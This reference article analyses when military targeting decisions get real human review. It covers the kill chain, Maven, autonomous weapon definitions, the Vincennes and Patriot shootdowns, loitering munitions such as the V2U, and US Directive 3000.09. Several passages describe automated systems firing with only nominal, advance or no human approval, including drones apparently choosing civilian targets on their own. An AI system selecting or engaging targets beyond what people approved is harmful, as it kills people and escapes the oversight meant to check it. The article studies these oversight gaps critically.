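# Human review of strategic military decisions: what is required, what counts, and how the unreviewed share is measured

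## Military decisions and the points at which a human can review them

Human review of a military decision means that a person checks the decision before it takes effect and has the power to refuse it. Armed forces have long had procedures for this, in which staff officers question a plan, lawyers read the file on a target, and a commander signs. The subject has become contentious because software now does much of the work before the commander signs, and some weapons can pick a target afterwards. Governments usually reply that a person will stay in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study of military software from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens with his words.

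A promise like Cooper's is compatible with very different arrangements. An analyst may spend a day on the evidence for one building. An officer may approve a list of buildings that software drew up, without opening the files. A ship's captain may switch the air defenses to automatic and leave the choice of targets to the computer for the next hour. Direct human review means that a person with authority to refuse examines the evidence for one specific decision before it takes effect. Only the analyst's work meets that definition, and only if she has the authority to refuse. To estimate the share of decisions made without such review, we need to know where a military decision begins and ends, who takes part in it, and which decisions are important enough to count as strategic.

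### One air strike, step by step

At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, early in the US invasion of Iraq, someone reportedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 American controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber there, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) uses the strike to introduce what the military calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The sequence goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

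An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes who does what at each step of targeting. The Air Force released a revision on May 1, 2026. Its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists changes including new requirements on reducing civilian harm and fifty revised definitions.

In the *find* step, sensors or informants produce the first sign of a possible target, such as a shape on a drone's video, an intercepted call or, in Baghdad, a sighting. Commanders decide in advance which areas to watch and which kinds of target matter most, and staff then put forward the detections that meet those criteria. Software now does much of the searching. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and others that sift phone calls, radio broadcasts and social media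 posts. A person can review what these models flag but may never see what they miss.

In the *fix* step, staff turn more sensors on the detection to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The decision to take those sensors off other work can go up to the air component commander, who runs the air campaign, but the duty staff in the campaign's headquarters often make it themselves. They also have to positively identify the target, a judgment the Air Force treats as crucial to having a valid target. Software helps by matching reports from different sensors and merging them into one record. In the *track* step, staff keep the target in view. If the sensors lose it, staff go back to fixing it, or even to finding it again.

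Most of the legal and moral judgment happens in the *target* step, which can also take the longest. Staff choose a desired effect and a weapon, and they estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. They check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire) and a list of places that nobody may strike, then seek approval. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, may keep the authority to approve or delegate it to the air component commander, who may delegate it further, for instance to the chief of the duty staff. For certain sensitive targets, the authority may belong to someone above the joint force commander. The best-known American program at this step is the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence and targeting data together on one screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco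 describe how, once a person approves, Maven automatically sends the target information and the fire orders to the artillery units.

In the *engage* step, controllers confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. On planned missions, that operator normally has the authority to release the weapon. On unplanned ones, a controller outside the aircraft may first have to clear the crew to attack. The crew can still hold fire, but by then other people have settled most questions about the target's identity and the attack's legality, using evidence the crew may not have seen.

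The last step is *assess*, in which sensors observe the site again and staff judge whether the strike had its intended effect and whether to attack again. The crater in Baghdad showed that the bombs had gone off, but not whether the sighting was accurate. Saddam Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

The six steps do not always happen in sequence. Staff run some in parallel to save time. When an armed drone spots a target it can hit itself, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and targeting and engagement can follow without a lengthy approval process. The U.S. Air Force lists lack of time for coordination as one risk of such attacks.

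Strikes that staff plan in advance go through the same judgments more slowly. The standard air planning cycle lasts 72 hours. Staff spend the first 12 turning the commander's guidance into a directive and about a day after that nominating and ranking targets. Planners then match weapons and aircraft to the list until roughly 18 hours before the flying day begins, and they take about six more hours to write the order that sends the aircraft out. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and headquarters usually works on five daily orders at once, at different stages. So someone may review the evidence for a target thoroughly two days before the bomb falls, and that review may be out of date by the time it does.

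Software has already reduced the number of people who take part in targeting. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that went rather badly. By 2022 the corps had 20 people doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licenses. These figures measure labor, though, and much of the old labor was clerical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that in recent versions of the air planning cycle, staff built the target list in spreadsheets and slides that they struggled to keep consistent. Removing that work could give officers more time for each target, or it could just give them more targets.

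### Software that recommends and weapons that select

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and recommends targets or plans but does not itself fire. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large bodies of data. Wood and colleagues use the "OODA loop", American officer John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, to describe where decision-support systems contribute. The systems first turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, and can then generate and rank courses of action. In principle they leave the acting to others, but a program that sends out fire orders upon approval does part of the acting as well.

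US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that arguably meet the definition of autonomy are not new. The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters by the early 1990s. It also describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack when the drone is used in the field. The manufacturer and the military could change that without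 building a new aircraft.

Rules about autonomous weapons apply to the weapon itself. Just Security points out that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on parts of the kill chain that come before and after anyone aims and fires, where the definitions in those rules fit poorly. The type of weapon used does not show whether a person examined the evidence. Suppose a program recommends a house as a target, an officer approves it within seconds, and a pilot drops an ordinary guided bomb. The strike involves no autonomous weapon, but a machine picked the house and perhaps nobody looked at why. Conversely, a commander might study a stretch of sea for hours, satisfy herself that only enemy warships are there, and then release a weapon that picks among them unaided.

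### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's position come from control engineering, where a loop is a cycle in which a system measures the result of its action and adjusts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces this usage to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed a finer scale of ten levels of automation while studying underwater robots that people steer remotely. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 10 the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most for weapons. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves, while at level 6 it tells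 the person its plan and goes ahead unless the person stops it.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, argued for banning "killer robots" and popularized a three-way classification of human control. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can stop it in time. The first two differ in practice largely when the operator is tired, distracted or unsure and does nothing, because an on-the-loop weapon will then fire and an in-the-loop weapon will not.

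Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with the Pentagon's and noted that the US term "autonomous weapon system" covers human-supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones. A campaigner and a US official can therefore both call a weapon "autonomous" but mean different things.

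DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the vocabulary of "in", "on" and "out of" the loop has outlived its use. His main reason, which is hard to dismiss, is that where the human stands depends on how one draws the loop. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers driving the car, but on the loop, watching, if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The same difficulty arises in Air Force plans for uncrewed "wingmen", in which a pilot in a crewed aircraft calls plays like a football coach and the uncrewed aircraft carry them out. Some would put that pilot in the loop and others on it, and a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it. In the Baghdad strike, people were plainly in the loop if it is drawn around the whole hour, but nobody was if it is drawn around only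 the final seconds of a guided bomb's fall.

DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. An officer who reads every page and one who clicks "approve" out of habit both count as in the loop. The terms are still useful for recording whether a system waits for a person. Commanders have not always wanted systems to wait. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for the air defense of North America, told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to keep up.

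### What makes a decision strategic

Military writers sort war into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements and battles. The operational level covers campaigns, which link battles to an aim within a theater. The strategic level covers national aims and the means for reaching them, including the choice to fight at all. One act can have effects at more than one level. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) says that attacks on enemy ground troops belong mostly to the tactical and operational levels, but can have more immediate strategic effects where the enemy places strategic value on those troops.

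A strategic decision is one that can change the course of a war or the relations between states. At least three tests can be used to decide whether a decision qualifies. A decision is strategic under an authority test if only a national leader, or someone close to that rank, may take it. It is strategic under a consequence test if its effects are large enough, and under a weapon test if it involves a certain kind of weapon, above all a nuclear one. These tests can give very different answers for the same decision, as four cases show.

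| Decision | Authority test | Consequence test | Weapon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch | Yes; in the United States, the president | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a war | Usually, though officers have done it without permission | Yes, on a scale unknown at the start | Usually no |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Depends on who may approve it under current rules | Anything from a brief outage to a cause of war | No |
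| USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner, 1988 | No; a ship's captain | Yes | No |

Only the nuclear launch passes all three, and even that depends on how "strategic" is defined. Arms-control negotiators often use the word only for nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. That would exclude a short-range nuclear missile, even though its use might well change a war more than anything else in it.

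The weapon test works poorly for the opening of a war, because most wars begin with conventional arms and a count that looked only at nuclear weapons would miss nearly all of them. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-02, Strategic Attack*, from August 2025, defines a strategic attack by its intended effect, whatever the weapon or platform. Wars also pose some problems for the authority test. In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army who had no formal authority to start a war blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and began the seizure of Manchuria without the approval of their government in Tokyo.

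The authority test's result for the cyberattack can change even if the attack itself does not. Under a 2012 directive, US cyber operations likely to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. A 2018 memorandum let the president delegate more of that authority to the defense secretary. The test is also somewhat circular, since leaders keep authority over the decisions they already consider strategic. The U.S. Air Force, for example, explains that command of strategic attacks may stay at higher levels because certain targets or effects are sensitive. The consequences are hard to predict as well, since planners of an attack on a power grid cannot be sure whether it will cause an hour-long blackout or a failure that spreads to hospitals and water pumps in the next province.

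The *Vincennes* is the hardest of the four cases. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending toward the ship. The Navy's inquiry later found that the ship's own records showed it climbing. The airliner did not reply to radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a 1980s air defense system that, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators switched that function on. But there was a human in the loop for this shot,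 because Rogers authorized it himself and had the authority to refuse.

This was a tactical decision by rank and by weapon, since a captain used conventional missiles to defend his ship, but it affected relations between states. Many Iranian leaders believed that the United States had shot the airliner down on purpose. About two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and historians still disagree about how much the shooting contributed to that decision. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

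The consequence test can be applied beforehand if it uses the effects the decision-maker expects, but those expectations depend on knowing what the target is. The U.S. Air Force uses a similar test for planned strikes. It treats a target as "sensitive" if the expected harm to civilians passes a national threshold, or if striking it may have adverse political ramifications, and such targets can then go up the chain of command for approval. Rogers expected to destroy one hostile fighter in the middle of a battle, so even an honest estimate of the consequences would have classed the shot as routine. The Air Force's criterion of intended effect would not have helped, because he intended to protect his ship. Rank and weapon type are known in advance, but they would also have classed the shot as tactical. The mistaken identification that gave the decision its strategic consequences also made it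 look tactical at the time, which is a problem for any rule that reserves careful review for strategic decisions, since it has to sort them before anyone fires.

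## What counts as direct human review

Captain Rogers authorized the shot at Flight 655, but it is less clear that he reviewed it, because he had under four minutes to notice that the ship's data contradicted his crew's reports.

Human review counts as direct if it meets five conditions. It must address a specific decision and happen before that decision takes effect. The reviewer must have evidence other than the machine's conclusion, enough time to examine it, and real authority to refuse. A review that meets all five conditions can still reach the wrong answer.

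### Five conditions

A decision is specific only if it concerns a target that the reviewer could point to. A brigade commander might spend a morning studying aerial photographs of a forest, satisfy herself that the artillery in it belongs to the enemy, and authorize drones to attack any gun they find there before dark. She has evidence, time and authority, and she decides before any attack happens. But her decision is not specific, because it covers any gun in the forest. When a drone hits one at four in the afternoon, nobody has looked at that gun or at who was standing next to it.

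To count, review must also happen while someone can still undo the decision. An investigator who examines a strike the next morning may have better evidence than was available at the time, weeks to study it, and the power to rule the attack unlawful, but can no longer stop it. Undoing the decision may still be possible for some time after launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot air defense missile for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* that operators can abort a Patriot in flight, so someone who used those seconds to check the target would still be in time.

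To illustrate the evidence condition, DiNapoli borrows an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which a person presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. Even with an hour for each light and complete freedom not to press, she cannot review anything, because the light is the machine's conclusion and she has nothing to compare it with. Nearly all military evidence passes through some software, so requiring evidence that no machine has touched would be impractical. A workable test is whether the material could show the reviewer that the machine is wrong. Video of a house passes because it could show children coming out to play, while a confidence score of 94 percent fails because it only restates the conclusion with a number attached. The reviewer also has to look at the evidence, so an officer who could watch the video but never plays it has not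 reviewed anything.

Operators of C-RAM, an American gun system that DiNapoli also discusses, have little time to review targets. The system protects bases by firing hundreds of 20-millimeter rounds at incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator said that the job begins to reach the limits of what people can react to. Peter Asaro, a scholar who co-founded a committee for robot arms control, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if there is enough time to deliberate. The time needed varies by case, but the reviewer must have long enough to examine the available evidence and be able to reach a different answer from the machine's.

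The time reviewers can spend on each decision depends on staffing as well as the speed of the battle. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine's experience, describes an AI platform called Avengers that can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in camera footage. People then validate the flagged assets. If each one took five minutes, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. At an hour each, it would take 300 people. *Human vs. Machine* warns that exhausted analysts may end up rubber-stamping what they cannot re-evaluate. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the volume without knowing how many analysts there are.

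Authority is the condition outsiders find hardest to check. Suppose an analyst studies a file for an hour and concludes that the supposed arms depot is a bakery, but her job is only to forward the file with comments, and the officer who approves the strike never reads them. She meets every other condition for review but has no power to stop the strike. An officer may also have that power formally but not in practice, for instance if he must justify every refusal to a general but never an approval.

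Giving one person more authority can leave another too little time to act. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and reserved it for its own controllers, who had a wider view of the airspace. But Hawley points out that a missile attack is often over too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

Asaro would also require the person to be trained and accountable. An operator who cannot interpret a radar display cannot review the evidence it shows, and Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew fully automated in practice. Accountability is separate from review, since a commander may have to answer for a strike he learned about only after it was over.

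Other definitions are broader. In *Losing the Loop* (US National Defense University, 2026), Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, and they accept that people may exercise it through "upstream design authority". James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Design choices matter a great deal, as the Patriot's programming will show. But if writing the code counted as review, almost every choice a machine made would count as reviewed, and the term could no longer distinguish targets a person had studied from those that nobody had studied.

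### Four kinds of approval

Decisions can fall short of direct review in quite different ways. The following four-way sorting is this reference's own and has no official standing.

| Category | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review | Someone who can refuse examines the evidence for this decision in time | An analyst with power to remove a building from the target list spends a day on its file |
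| Nominal approval | Someone approves this decision without examining the evidence | An officer signs the list without opening the files |
| Advance approval | Someone approves a class of targets, an area or a mode, and the machine chooses later | A captain switches the air defenses to automatic for an hour |
| No approval | Nobody approves this decision or any class that includes it | A drone attacks a village outside the area its crew chose |

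Several people usually handle a strike decision, and the highest level of review by any one of them determines its row in the table. If an analyst properly studied a building's file and could have removed the building from the target list, the decision had direct review, even if the general who signed the list read none of the file.

Nominal and advance approval are easy to confuse when one signature covers many targets. Suppose an officer signs a fixed list of fifty buildings without opening any of the files. She has nominally approved fifty decisions. Critics make roughly this charge about machine-generated target lists in Gaza. If the software can instead add a fifty-first building later under the same signature, she has approved that one in advance. The order of the rows is a poor guide to how careful anyone was. The commander with the photographs of the forest gave only advance approval,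 but she may well have thought harder than an officer who clicks through nominal approvals all day.

### Weapons that choose after launch

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises it as a fully autonomous weapon that finds, identifies and destroys enemy radars. IAI also tells customers they can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. A crew that does so has no evidence to examine about any particular radar. It gives advance approval for an area, a period and a kind of radio signal, and the signal carries no information about what is next to the antenna.

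An air force could use the same drone differently. Suppose intelligence officers photograph one radar on a hill, establish that no other radar is operating within the Harpy's search area, and send the drone to destroy it. The drone then has only one radar to find, and the officers have directly reviewed the decision to strike it. The categories apply to decisions rather than weapons, so uses of the same weapon can fall into different categories.

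The target an operator selected can change during a mission. Directive 3000.09 allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance has spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. According to Just Security, the directive is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and such a hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

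If the officer studied the reconnaissance images, an attack on the intact formation has had direct review, even if the drones divide the tanks among themselves. Her evidence covers every vehicle in the group. Once the tanks disperse, each drone has to judge whether the tank below it is one she saw, and nobody has reviewed that judgment. Twenty minutes after the sighting, a tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, a circle of more than 300 square kilometers that may contain other tanks, including friendly or surrendering ones. The later attacks have advance approval if the officer's order allowed for a search of the area, but not if she approved only an attack on the formation.

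Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify because accounts differ on what the drones did autonomously. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks parked near airbases deep inside Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts 12 aircraft destroyed, most of them long-range bombers. According to the think tank CEPA, pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks while watching live video. A pilot who sees a parked bomber on her screen, recognizes it and steers the drone into it meets all five conditions, provided she is free to break off the attack.

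Some of the drones lost their signal, however. According to an SBU statement quoted by Janes, these drones switched to artificial intelligence on a preplanned route, and the warhead went off on reaching "a specifically designated target". If a person had designated that aircraft from recent images, the drone was carrying out a reviewed decision, much as a cruise missile does. Just Security describes more independent drones, with onboard computer vision that could identify and prioritize targets, although it also says that operators picked the final target groups on their screens. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that engineers had trained the software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would hit weak spots. Letting the software choose where to strike a bomber matters little, but if it also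 chose which bomber to strike, the human decision would count as advance approval. The SBU said only that "some" drones flew on alone, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 12 wrecks those drones caused.

Russia's V2U, another loitering munition, has moved further from human control. Ukrainian military intelligence says that it can use AI to search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that a pilot could also steer it by hand over the mobile network. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones the Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Without a link, nobody can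 examine what the drone has found or call it off, so the launch crew can at most give approval in advance.

It is unclear whether a person approved a well-known attack by V2U drones in May 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said that seven of the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk, formed a circle, and attacked. CSIS writes that the group had deviated from a planned mission and takes this as a sign that the drones chose the targets themselves. If they did, and if no order covered the village, nobody approved the attack. But drones that the Ukrainians intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so pilots may have been steering. Long War Journal suggests that the programmers may instead have programmed the drones to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because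 soldiers often use them. If so, a person approved that class of target in advance, however indefensibly. The missing modems are much stronger evidence than this incident, since a drone without a receiver cannot take orders.

### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

The Patriot missile system can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorize each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator halts it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly anything on the radar would have been hostile. Over Iraq in 2003, however, nearly all the traffic was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It found that the operating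 protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Patriots shot down two of the friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what the Patriot crew saw. A symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

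The crew made one specific decision and could have held fire. The electronic query was a check, because a reply would have been evidence against the computer's classification. But the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for that classification, so the crew learned nothing new from the silence. The computer's other criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. On this account, the shot is close to the border between direct review and nominal approval, but nominal approval fits better because the crew had almost no evidence that could have shown the machine to be wrong. They broke no rules, and the American investigation found no negligence (American Forces Press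 Service, 2004).

Hawley's account implies that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time, whereas the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. If the computer fired and the crew failed to stop it, the Tornado case belongs under advance approval.

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that the software took for a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile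 found no ballistic missile where it was heading and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

The F/A-18 engagement counts as unapproved, even though trained people were at every console, because any approval requires the person to know what the order will set off. Somebody had selected automatic mode, which could be called advance approval, but the commanders suspended that approval when they put the launchers on standby, and the officer who lifted the suspension did not know he was doing so. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the launch crew may not even have known they had engaged an aircraft.

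When a weapon fires unless someone vetoes it, a supervisor who studies a track, concludes that it is hostile and deliberately lets the weapon fire has carried out direct review, because the definition doesn't require her to press a button. However, the result and the record would be the same if she had fallen asleep. The sensible default is to treat such shots as advance approval unless there is other evidence, such as a log of what the supervisor opened, that she examined that particular track. Hawley observes that officials have long accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as "positive human control" of air defenses.

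Some weapon systems act too fast for even an alert supervisor to stop them. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief describes defensive systems of this sort as firing within fractions of a second. A veto that nobody could use in time adds no human review beyond the approval someone gave when switching the system on. Whether it would be wise to require more during a mass drone attack is a separate question.

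### Reviewers who see only a machine's account

An officer may have twenty minutes, full authority and a well-written page about one building, which AI produced from intercepts and video that she does not open. Whether this is direct review depends on what the page contains. She may notice something the software missed if the page includes the images themselves. If it contains only the software's description of them, a school that the software overlooked will be missing from the page too, and she cannot discover it by reading carefully. Her approval is then nominal, though it may feel to her like diligent work. Annett and Giordano argue that AI systems partly determine a decision when they rank, frame and narrow the information before a person sees it.

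When a human analyst writes the summary a commander relies on, at least one person has looked at the evidence, and if she can also stop the strike, her work counts as direct review. When software writes it, possibly nobody has looked. Commanders have always relied on summaries, though, and people write bad ones. Rogers relied on spoken reports from his crew, which were wrong while the ship's data were right, and an accurate AI summary might well have saved Flight 655. Plenty of decisions from before AI would also fail the test, because nobody who read the files had the power to refuse.

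A check by a second AI does not count as direct review, because the checker is not a person. It may still prevent many mistakes, particularly if the second AI uses different sensors or data. If both systems work from the same faulty track, the second may confirm the first's error. Annett and Giordano warn of decisions that rest on a system's own outputs rather than on conditions someone has verified outside the system. Suppose the checker passes 95 of 100 recommendations and sends the five doubtful ones to an officer, who examines them properly. Those five get direct review. The other 95 do not, though they have advance approval if a commander authorized the arrangement.

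### When a credit score is the decision

The European Union's highest court has ruled on a very similar problem in consumer lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A company can seemingly avoid the article by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends, much as an army can have an officer sign.

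The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a negative report on her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. But the lender generally did not have the information needed to explain the score.

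The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It also reasoned that if the score were only a "preparatory act", companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them, and the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

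The GDPR does not cover national security, so the ruling does not bind armies, but it is still a useful precedent. The judges considered what had determined the outcome, not just who had formally made the decision. By the same reasoning, if officers approve nearly everything a targeting program recommends, the recommendation counts as the decision. The GDPR's safeguards are harder to apply to military decisions. Under some of the exceptions, the company must let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the result, which can happen after the refusal. A bank can still grant the loan a month later, but reviewing a missile strike afterward cannot undo it.

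The CJEU also used a different test. It considered how strongly the score influenced the result, while direct review depends on what the person examined. Suppose an officer studies the video for every target and agrees with a very accurate program 98 times out of 100. By the court's reasoning, the program may well be making the decisions, but all 100 have had direct review. The Cipher Brief recommends treating near-100-percent approval under heavy load as a warning sign and auditing how often people overrule the machine. That is sound advice as long as nobody treats the rate itself as proof, since an officer could reject every third target without opening a file and have a rate that raises no concern.

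## What written policy requires for conventional force

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, does not require anyone to examine the evidence for a particular target. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons that carry out part of an attack by themselves. Nearly all of its specific requirements apply to engineers, testers and senior officials. People who authorize or operate such a weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

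The law of war comes closer to requiring review. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon also tells commanders, in its law-of-war manual, to take feasible precautions to verify targets. What is feasible depends on the situation. A planner with two days can study a building's file, while Captain Rogers had under four minutes. The protocol doesn't specify whether a commander may rely on a program's conclusion, so lawyers can disagree about whether an officer who trusts well-tested software has done enough.

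### Who picks the target

Directive 3000.09 has three categories of weapon.

| Category | Who picks the target | Do senior officials have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and end the attack | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with nobody necessarily watching | Yes, except for non-lethal uses such as jamming equipment |

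A specific target group can be one formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. An order to destroy any T-72 in a valley therefore requires an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has to find the T-72s itself. This boundary is similar to the one between deciding on a specific target and giving advance approval.

However, the Department of Defense does not specify how carefully an operator has to choose a target. Target selection means identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Software may find the candidates and display them to the operator. If she taps the top one without looking at the image, she has still selected it, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets.

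The category also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon could do. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Commanders may not switch such a weapon to autonomous use without the approval required for autonomous weapons, but the directive does not require engineers to remove the capability.

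The first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operator, they could attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. The 2023 version does not include this rule. The practical difference may be small, because a drone meant to select targets itself when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and so needs senior approval anyway. But the old rule addressed a situation that is now common in Ukraine, where jamming constantly cuts the link to drones, and testers could check whether a weapon complied with it.

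Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. This change probably matters less. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement applies to the weapon's design, a weapon can satisfy it even if its operator never looks at the screen.

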